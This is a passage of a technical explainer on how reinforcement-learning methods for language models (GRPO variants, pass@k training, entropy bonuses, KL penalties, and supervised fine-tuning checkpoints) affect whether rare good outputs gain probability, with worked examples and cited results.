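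The loss in average reward grows with the number of poor outputs. If one output is worth 1.0 and a thousand others are worth 0.1 each, the best ends with a probability of 1% and the average reward is 0.11. With rewards of 0 and 1 this loss disappears, because wrong outputs end with zero probability and all correct ones are equally likely. Adding a constant to every reward would give wrong outputs some probability again, even though it makes no difference to the ordinary gradient.

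Reweighting doesn't help an outcome that the policy never samples, because there is no reward to scale up. In the exact equations, the push on a rare outcome doesn't depend on its probability. But with sampling, most groups miss the outcome, so the average push on it is again proportional to its probability.

Even when the rare outcome appears, IPS-GRPO may give it no more weight than GRPO does. In a group with one copy of an answer worth 1.0 and 15 copies of an answer worth 0.9, IPS scales the rewards to 16 and 0.96, but after GRPO's normalization the lone answer scores 3.87 with or without IPS. If the lone answer were worth only 0.5, GRPO would score it at −3.87, while IPS-GRPO would still score it at +3.87.

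The definition of an outcome matters just as much in mathematics. If every written solution counts as a separate outcome, each has a share of 1/16 and nothing changes. If the outcome is the final answer, all correct solutions have the same share, and normalization again cancels the scaling. IPS-GRPO differs from GRPO only if something distinguishes between kinds of correct solution, as HypoSpace does by checking which valid answer the model gave.

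### Extra reward for unlikely proofs

He and colleagues use a milder correction for the rank bias they found in theorem proving. They rank the G attempts at a theorem by their probability under the current policy, with rank 0 for the most likely, and set the reward to

rᵢ = Rᵢ · (1 − 0.25 · (G − rankᵢ)/G)

where Rᵢ is 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one. The most likely attempt earns 0.75 if it is valid, and the least likely earns nearly 1. An invalid proof still earns nothing, so rarity alone is worthless. The multiplier stays in the update, and this "unlikeliness reward" works against it by raising the advantage of rare proofs.

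If the three most likely of four attempts are valid, GRPO gives each valid proof a score of 0.58. The unlikeliness reward changes these scores to 0.40, 0.57 and 0.75, from the most to the least likely proof. When nearly all attempts succeed, the most likely valid proofs can even get negative scores because their rewards fall below the group's mean. For example, if 31 of 32 attempts are valid and the invalid one is the least likely, the 12 most likely proofs get negative scores.

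The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version solved during one pass, with 32 attempts per theorem.

| Training method | Theorems solved |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward, one update per batch | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two updates per batch | 8,065 |

The last three versions also used a KL penalty five times as strong as GRPO's. On its own, the stronger penalty stopped the decline in success at large numbers of attempts but brought little improvement over the original model. The unlikeliness reward improved success on held-out theorems at large numbers of attempts and slightly reduced it at one and two attempts.

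Reusing each batch for extra rounds of updates achieves a similar gain but takes more time. Generating and checking a batch took about 120 seconds, and each round of updates added about 70. Rounds beyond the third made training unstable. The unlikeliness reward needs no extra rounds, although the run that reversed rank bias combined it with two rounds per batch.

In a larger run, the combined recipe roughly matched DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning version of the same prover. With 128 attempts per theorem, it solved 50.6% of the standard miniF2F test set and 88.8% of the researchers' held-out theorems, while DeepSeek's model solved 51.2% and 87.5%. A possible side effect is a preference for longer proofs, which usually have lower total probabilities and so would rank as unlikely.

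### A higher clipping limit

When training makes several updates per batch, clipping at the usual limit of 20% slows the growth of rare tokens' probabilities. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%, a change called Clip-Higher.

A token with a probability of 1% can now reach 1.28% in one batch, instead of 1.2%. If it reached the limit in every batch, it would rise from 1% to 50% in 16 batches instead of 22. The change raises this limit but leaves the factor π(a) the same, so it has no effect on the first update of a batch.

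The tokens that hit the upper limit in DAPO's runs had an average probability below 20%, which supports the diagnosis. Entropy also stayed higher after the change, consistent with Chen, Li and colleagues' measurements.

Adding Clip-Higher raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only from 36% to 38%. The complete recipe reached 50%, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from replacing prompts whose rollouts were all right or all wrong. The techniques were added one after another, so the gain from Clip-Higher might have been different in another order.

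### Training on pass@k

Training on pass@k rewards a set of k rollouts if at least one is correct. If the policy solves a prompt with probability P, the gradient of the new objective is

∇[1 − (1 − P)^k] = k(1 − P)^(k−1) · ∇P

The pass@k gradient for a prompt is the ordinary gradient times a positive number, as Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) stress in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*. Pass@k therefore changes how much each prompt counts, but not which of its correct answers gains probability. For a single prompt with exact gradients, the policy follows the same path as in ordinary training, at a different speed. It leaves a plateau of wrong answers up to k times as fast, but among equally rewarded correct answers, the most probable one still increases its lead.

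Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, suggest that a smart policy would write k different solutions to cover more possibilities. The formula only partly supports this, because the k rollouts are independent draws and pass@k depends only on P, the probability that a single rollout is correct. A policy that always writes the same correct solution therefore has a perfect pass@k. Variety can help while the policy has no reliable approach to a new problem, but the objective gives no extra reward for a second correct approach.

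Their simplest method splits the rollouts into sets of k and gives every member the score of its set. A cheaper one reuses the same rollouts in many random sets. With 32 rollouts it came close to the pass@k results of the simple method with 128, at a quarter of the cost. The third averages over all possible sets, which removes the randomness. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives the resulting formulas. If F is the share of possible sets that contain no correct answer, every correct answer gets a score of

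√(F / (1 − F))

With k = 1, this is GRPO's score. With k = 4 and 16 rollouts, a lone success scores 1.73, compared with 3.87 under GRPO. If half the rollouts succeed, each success scores 0.20 instead of 1.00. With 13 or more successes, every set of four rollouts contains a success, so the prompt produces no update. The score shifts training towards hard prompts by shrinking the updates on easy ones.

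The table uses the earlier group, with eight copies of one correct answer, two of another and six wrong answers. For the unlikeliness reward, the wrong answers are assumed to rank as the least likely.

| Method | Push on common correct answer | Push on rare correct answer | Total push on wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | +0.39 | +0.10 | −0.48 |
| Unlikeliness reward | +0.37 | +0.12 | −0.48 |
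| Pass@4 | +0.046 | +0.011 | −0.057 |
| IPS-GRPO | 0 | +0.31 | −0.31 |

GRPO and pass@4 both reinforce the common answer four times as strongly as the rare one. The unlikeliness reward lowers this ratio to about three. Only IPS-GRPO narrows the gap between the two answers.

Graded rewards give the objective more power. The natural extension is max@k, the expected best reward among k rollouts. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) credits Tang and colleagues with first using reinforcement learning to optimize pass@k, and Walder and Karkhanis with the extension to graded rewards. If M is the best reward among the other k − 1 rollouts, the push on output a is

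k · π(a) · (E[max(r(a), M)] − E[best of k])

An output now earns credit only for what it adds to the rest of the set. In the three-output example, the ordinary gradient lowers the best output's probability when the probabilities are 2%, 78% and 20%. With k = 8, a set almost always contains the rival, whose reward is 0.9, so another copy of it adds nothing. The push on the rival changes from +0.123 to −0.011, the push on the best output rises from 0.005 to 0.014, and the best output's probability goes up. But at the bad start, where most sets don't contain the rival, it still gets about four times the best output's push. The best output also still earns no credit if no rollout produces it.

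In *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), Walder and Karkhanis give low-noise estimators for any k up to the number of rollouts. They report that training with a higher k solved more problems, including harder ones, and made progress on difficult task sets where ordinary training stalled. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives pass@k versions of RLOO and GRPO, which likewise give a prompt no weight when too few of its rollouts fail.

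Researchers disagree about whether raising pass@k lowers pass@1. Chen, Qin and colleagues applied their method to a model that had already gone through ordinary reinforcement learning, and found that pass@k kept rising while pass@1 held steady or improved. Barakat and colleagues cite code-generation results from Walder and Karkhanis in which pass@1 fell as pass@k rose.

Barakat and colleagues explain the loss by interference between prompts. With k = 8, the gradient of a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time gets about seven million times the weight of one it solves 90% of the time. If updates that help the hard prompt hurt the easy ones, the combined update can lower the average success rate. They prove that for a small enough step this happens exactly when

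E[w(x) · a(x)] < 0

where w(x) is the weight k(1 − P)^(k−1) of prompt x, and a(x) is the dot product of that prompt's gradient with the average pass@1 gradient. Their experiments on mathematics and programming illustrate the effect in language models.

Both findings can hold under this condition, because whether pass@1 falls depends on which prompts are in the same training set. The condition may also explain why Walder and Karkhanis report that changing k gradually during training improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

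## Entropy bonuses, reference penalties and better starting points

Trainers can also add a term to the objective that keeps good outputs from becoming rare, make those outputs common before reinforcement learning begins, or train on outputs sampled from a different policy.

### The entropy bonus

The entropy of a policy is H = −Σ_a π(a) ln π(a). It is zero when one output has all the probability and highest when all outputs are equally likely. An entropy bonus adds τH to the average reward, where τ sets the bonus's weight. The exact gradient becomes

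∂(J + τH)/∂θ(a) = π(a) · [r(a) − τ ln π(a) − (J + τH)]

The entropy bonus term −τ ln π(a) gives rarer outputs more extra reward. With τ = 0.1, an output at 1% gets an extra 0.46 and an output at 50% gets 0.07. Each output's push is still multiplied by π(a), so the worse output can still pull ahead. At the bad start of the three-output example, the rival's push is 4.0 times the best output's, compared with 4.4 times without the bonus.

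The bonus helps most on the plateau. With two outputs, it changes the reward gap in the rate equation from Δ to Δ + τ ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the best output's probability. If p is 0.1%, a gap of 0.1 acts like a gap of 0.79. Reaching 50% from there takes about 770 time units instead of 5,064. In the three-output example, the best output overtakes the rival after fewer than 400 updates instead of about 7,600. But the escape time still grows almost in proportion to 1/p₀, because the extra reward grows only logarithmically as p falls.

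Mei and colleagues prove that the regularized policy converges exponentially fast under exact gradients. If M is the largest starting logit in absolute value and the learning rate η is at most 1/τ, the shortfall in J + τH after t updates is at most

(2K(τM + 1)²/τ) · exp(−2τηc(t − 1))

The constant c is the lowest probability that any output, not just the best one, has during training. In the three-output example, the worst output ends at about 0.009%, so at a learning rate of 0.4 the bound halves only about every 96,000 updates.

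The policy converges to a different place, however. The pushes vanish when r(a) − τ ln π(a) is the same for every output, which gives

π(a) ∝ exp(r(a)/τ)

For rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the policy ends up giving the three outputs probabilities of about 73%, 27% and almost zero. Its average reward is 0.973, which is better than the 0.9 from always choosing the second-best output but below the 1.0 from always choosing the best. The bonus also makes outputs with equal rewards equally likely, even if one had a lead earlier in training.

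The entropy bonus在 takes more probability away from the best output when there are more outputs. Suppose one token in a vocabulary of 30,715 earns a reward of 1 and every other token earns 0. With τ = 0.1, the good token ends at only 42%, because the bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability over the other tokens. To keep most of the probability on one good output among N bad ones, τ has to be below roughly Δ/ln N. A weight that small also helps less on the plateau. With τ = 0.01, the climb from 0.1% to 50% in the two-output case takes about 3,200 time units.

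Mei and colleagues suggest two ways around the bias. One is to train with the bonus until the best output is the most likely, then switch the bonus off. The best output then stays the most likely, so its probability stays at or above 1/K. Their bound on the length of the first phase grows like exp(1/τ), which is about 22,000 for τ = 0.1 before other factors, and it depends on the unknown reward gap. They suggest switching the bonus off when the policy has almost stopped changing. The other is to shrink τ slowly, in proportion to 1/ln t. They have only a partial proof for this method, but they conjecture that it can converge faster than the ordinary 1/t rate. Both analyses use exact gradients.

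### How entropy falls during training

In a tabular softmax, the second rate equation gives the change in entropy directly. If g(a) is the push on output a,

dH/dt = −Cov(ln π(a), g(a))

where the covariance weights each output by its probability. Entropy falls when likely outputs get the larger pushes. Since the ordinary push is π(a)(r(a) − J), the multiplier tends to make this covariance positive once the likely outputs are also the above-average ones. Chen and colleagues describe the same relationship for language models, where entropy rises if the rewarded answers are mostly the unlikely ones.

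Cui and colleagues measured the fall in eleven open models from four families, using three reinforcement-learning algorithms and no reference penalty. According to *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), entropy had dropped by 73% after 200 steps, about a twelfth of the way through training. By then the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The formula

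R = −a·exp(H) + b

fits the relationship between performance R and entropy H, with constants a and b for each setup. It implies a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy is gone.

*ENVS* (2026) reports that Cui and colleagues found a positive covariance throughout training with PPO, GRPO, RLOO and a variant of REINFORCE. Online policy gradients can increase entropy without an explicit bonus, although *ENVS* claims they can't. In the three-output example, entropy rises from 0.25 to about 0.81 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) while the rival displaces the worst output. It then falls to about 0.03 on the plateau and rises again to 0.69 as the best output gains probability.

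So a policy that leaves a plateau has to pass through higher entropy. A steady fall in entropy over a whole run suggests that such escapes are rare, or too few to show up in an average over many prompts. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the policy settled on the best output, since a policy with 99.6% of its probability on the best output has the same entropy as one with 99.6% on the rival.

Raising entropy indiscriminately doesn't seem to work well either. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) varied GRPO's clipping limits to get runs with different entropy levels. Mathematical performance got worse when entropy collapsed or exploded, and runs that stayed in a stable middle range did best. The paper suggests that very high entropy hurts because a very random policy rarely produces reasoning worth learning from.

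Cui and colleagues proposed acting only on the tokens with the highest covariance, which have both a high probability and a high advantage. Clip-Cov drops some of those tokens from the update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to them. *Recipe*, a page in the documentation for the verl training library, reports average improvements over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. The practitioner report *What Broke & Why* (2026) prefers Clip-Cov to a global entropy bonus. One of its runs without Clip-Cov kept its entropy, but its accuracy fluctuated. Another run, which used Clip-Cov, had an early lead but later collapsed to very short responses.

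### When a reference penalty makes the trap permanent

Many trainers penalize the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, and the objective becomes

J − β · Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a)/π_ref(a))

To find the best policy under this objective, add a Lagrange multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and set the derivative for each output to zero:

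r(a) − β[ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + 1] − λ = 0

Solving for π(a) gives π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β). *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same result, and points out that PPO and GRPO only approximate this objective in practice. For the best output and a rival, the normalizing constant cancels:

π(1)/π(2) = (π_ref(1)/π_ref(2)) · exp(Δ/β)

The best output therefore ends up ahead of the rival only if

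Δ > β · ln(π_ref(2)/π_ref(1))

If the rival starts 1,000 to 1 ahead in the reference policy and the reward gap is 0.1, β must be below 0.1/6.91, or about 0.0145. The table gives the end points when these two outputs are the only ones with any probability.

| Penalty weight β | Final probability of the best output |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.3% |
| 0.02 | 13% |
| 0.0145 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 96% |
| 0.005 | more than 99.99% |

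Above the threshold, more updates can't help, because the policy has already reached the objective's optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the penalty equals an entropy bonus of weight β plus an adjustment of β ln π_ref(a) to each output's reward. With β = 0.02 and a reference probability of 0.1%, the adjustment is −0.138. That outweighs a reward gap of 0.1, so the rival has the higher adjusted reward. A small initial probability, which causes a delay in ordinary training, can therefore decide the outcome under the penalty.

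The trap matters mostly when reward gaps are small. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a correct answer that starts with a probability of 0.1% still ends at 96%. Many recent experiments, including those of Cui and colleagues, also set β to zero.

As β drops below the threshold, the best output quickly takes nearly all the probability. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies the formula to whole strategies and derives how small β must be for one strategy to dominate. With a starting share of 0.1% and a gap of 0.1, the best strategy reaches 99% once β is below about 0.0087. The policy keeps a substantial mixture only in a narrow range around the threshold, which is consistent with the remark in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that the penalty needs careful tuning.

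*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the penalized optimum gives every output some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a policy concentrates on very few outputs. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same optimum. The probability that the optimum gives an output can be almost zero. With β = 0.001, a typical low setting, a reward gap of 0.1 changes the ratio between two outputs' probabilities by a factor of exp(100).

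They also consider two outputs that earn the same reward. In that case exp(Δ/β) is 1, so the outputs keep the ratio they had in the reference policy. The project page, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), notes that lowering β does not help the rarer one. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore see the loss of variety as a consequence of the objective, whichever algorithm optimizes it.

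For ties, that explanation covers only part of the problem. A penalized objective preserves a lead of 1.5 to 1, whereas the ordinary gradient enlarges it without limit. So if a model's correct answers all earn the same reward but become less varied than they were in the reference policy, the penalized optimum can't be the reason. The multiplier could be, even in a penalized run, because training that starts from the reference policy enlarges the lead before the penalty pulls it back. With β = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.4, pulling it back takes thousands of updates, so a run might stop long before it reaches its optimum.

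GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, which adjusts the rewards so that the optimal policy spreads probability evenly over good outputs. It picks a good output that is common under the reference policy as an anchor, and raises the reward of each rarer good output by β times the log of the ratio between the anchor's reference probability and that output's. If the anchor is 1,000 times as likely and β = 0.01, the increase is only 0.069. They report more variety without a loss of quality in language models and in chemical language models. MARA can raise the reward of a rare output only if the policy samples it.

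### Choosing a checkpoint before reinforcement learning

Before reinforcement learning, developers often run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions, save checkpoints along the way and continue from the one with the highest pass@1. But a checkpoint can score well because it puts most of its probability on one way of answering.

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) tested this rule on programming problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes over 5,000 worked solutions, then trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps, using eight rollouts per prompt and no reference penalty. The table shows averages over three runs. The last column comes from a separate evaluation with 128 samples per problem.

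| Passes of SFT | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 after RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The checkpoint with the highest pass@1 ended up worst on both measures. The gap between the first and last rows is 33 percentage points in one column but only four in the other, so the ranking looks more reliable than the size of the gap. In the larger evaluation, all five checkpoints also lost pass@10 during reinforcement learning.

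Aphale and Liu attribute the failure to a lack of useful groups. If a policy solves a prompt with probability p, all eight rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, and the group then produces no update. When p is below 8.3%, this happens to more than half the groups. In one run, the most heavily fine-tuned checkpoint fell to a pass@1 of 2% by step 200, a rate at which about 85% of groups produce no update.

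This explains why the policy stayed at 2%, but not why it fell that far. The checkpoint started with the highest pass@1, well above the threshold, so at first it should have had more useful groups than the others. Groups without a signal would leave accuracy unchanged. Aphale and Liu attribute the further decline to leftover momentum in the optimizer and to weight decay, but don't test this explanation.

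Entropy isn't clearly a better predictor than pass@1 either. Across runs, entropy had a rank correlation of +0.69 with peak pass@10, and pass@1 had one of −0.75. Both quantities change with the amount of fine-tuning, so the experiment can't separate them. The entropy figure also covers only the first token of an answer. Aphale and Liu recommend rejecting checkpoints with entropy below 0.18 nats, but that rule would reject the 1.9-pass checkpoint, which had the best pass@10 after training.

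A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, didn't show the pattern. Its entropy fell from 0.399 to 0.185 with more fine-tuning, yet every checkpoint reached a peak pass@10 between 86% and 89%. Its pass@1 was at least 35% from the start. Low entropy may therefore do harm only when the model is also weak.

Neither a reference penalty nor label smoothing (which spreads some of the target probability over other tokens) fixed the collapsed Qwen checkpoint. This is unsurprising for the penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference that already rarely gives other answers.

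In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found similar reversals on logic puzzles. They compared 19 models fine-tuned with different objectives and then trained with identical reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-1.7B, the objective that scored best after fine-tuning scored worst after reinforcement learning. That objective trained the model only on tokens to which it already gave a high probability, which fits the idea that fine-tuning had narrowed the policy.

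They instead blame a mismatch between the solutions in the fine-tuning data and those the model would write itself. Their method, PEAR, gives more weight to a solution or token if the model being trained is more likely than the model that produced the data to write it or what follows it. On the puzzles, PEAR raised pass@1 after reinforcement learning from 13.1% to 38.3% in the best case. On AIME 2025, the largest gain in pass@8 was from 5% to 35%.

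PEAR probably helps without weakening the rich-get-richer effect. In its simplest version, each solution's weight is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. If the weights aren't limited, this weighting turns the supervised gradient, averaged over correct solutions, back into a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for correct answers, which restores the multiplier. The gains suggest that a policy needs solutions it will revisit, and that spreading probability evenly over other solutions isn't enough.

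### Putting several methods into the policy first

In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) tried to make alternative solution methods common before reinforcement learning. They took about 7,100 grade-school problems and prompted Llama 3.2 3B to solve each one using strategies from George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards or splitting the problem into parts. They sampled 128 candidates per strategy, discarded wrong answers and kept the one that best followed the strategy. They then trained the model on up to 64 of its own solutions per problem.

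This hardly changed pass@1, which averaged 11.1% on six mathematics benchmarks before the extra training and 11.5% after it with 64 solutions. STaR, an established method that trains on the model's own correct solutions without asking for variety, reached 13.0%. But after GRPO, the models that had learned several strategies did better than both STaR and direct GRPO on every benchmark, with pass@64 gains of 2.3 to 6.6 percentage points over direct GRPO. With a fixed training budget, several approaches per problem also worked better than one approach to more problems.

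RRV and colleagues offer a calculation for a single sampled token. If the policy gives the token a probability of 1 − ε, one update changes that probability by about ηAε², where A is the advantage. If N tokens share the probability evenly, the change is about

ηA · (1/N)(1 − 1/N)

With ε = 1%, the first is 0.0001ηA, while with two equal tokens the second is 0.25ηA. A nearly certain policy therefore changes very little, even when a sample shows that it is wrong. An even start also keeps any useful method from beginning with a much lower probability than the others.

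Earlier training also affects reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess so that they could control the whole training process. They pretrained models of 5 million to one billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. The pretraining loss predicted performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and rewards rose faster in models pretrained on more data. A one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

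On easy chess puzzles, reinforcement learning amplified correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard ones, it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent. A rare output can therefore overtake likelier ones within an ordinary run, at least in chess, where positions usually have only a few dozen legal moves and even an unlikely one is sampled fairly often. Longer pretraining and longer fine-tuning seem to have different effects. More pretraining helped Shen and colleagues' models, while repeated passes over the same 5,000 solutions hurt Aphale and Liu's weaker one. The supervised stage also narrowed the later gains in Bansal and colleagues' work on pretraining checkpoints.

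### Sampling from an older policy

Sampling from a separate policy q breaks the rich-get-richer loop, because q doesn't change when the trained policy does. If each sampled output's log-probability rises in proportion to its reward, the average push is

q(a)r(a) − J(q)π(a)

where J(q) is the average reward under q. When q and π are the same, this is the usual π(a)(r(a) − J). Once they differ, an output that has nearly vanished from π still gets a push of about q(a)r(a). The trainer must leave out the usual correction for sampling from another policy, which multiplies each update by π(a)/q(a) and brings the factor π(a) back.

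*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple version of this idea. The trainer freezes a copy of the current policy, takes S gradient steps on samples from the copy, then freezes a new copy and repeats. With S = 1 this is REINFORCE without a baseline.

During a stage, the pushes reach zero at π(a) = q(a)r(a)/J(q). A completed stage therefore multiplies the ratio of the best output to a rival by r(1)/r(2), however rare the best output is, so it has no rich-get-richer effect. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, each stage improves the ratio by 11%, and the best output overcomes a 1,000-to-1 deficit in 66 stages. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, one completed stage eliminates the wrong answers and leaves the ratios among the correct ones unchanged.

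The catch is that fitting a rare output accurately takes many steps. If the best output starts at a small probability x, Wang and colleagues show that a stage length proportional to 1/x is enough. The total is then at most of order

(1/x) · ln(1/x)

gradient steps. With S = 1, for K outputs that have a clear second best, the number of steps is at least of order

1/x^(K−1)

The exponent arises because the logits keep a constant sum. The best output can't recover until each of the K − 2 poorer outputs has become about as rare as the best one, which lowers each of their logits by about ln(1/x). The rival's logit rises by the total of these drops, (K − 2) ln(1/x), adding to its original lead of ln(1/x). With three outputs, making the best one ten times rarer multiplies the delay by about 100 when S is 1, but only by a little more than ten with suitably stale samples.

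Wang and colleagues' simulations were consistent with this. One output earned a reward of 1, another earned 0.7, and all the others earned 0.3. With S = 1, training improved quickly and then stalled 0.3 below the best reward. With S = 512, it improved more slowly at first but eventually approached the best reward.

Stale samples help little when the best output is already common. For any fixed S, training has two time scales. At first, if S is large, each stage removes at most a constant fraction of the shortfall, however many steps it contains. Near the optimum, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of gradient steps, and S no longer affects the rate. In a simulation that began with 70% on the best output, larger values of S lagged at first and later caught up.

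The gain from completed stages depends on the ratio of the rewards, not their difference, so adding a constant to every reward slows progress. Rewards of 2.0 and 1.9 would need 135 stages instead of 66. The analysis also assumes unlimited samples and a tabular softmax. With limited samples, the frozen policy has to produce the best output at least once. At x = 0.0001%, that takes around a million rollouts per stage, though another source, such as a stronger model or a person, could supply the output instead.
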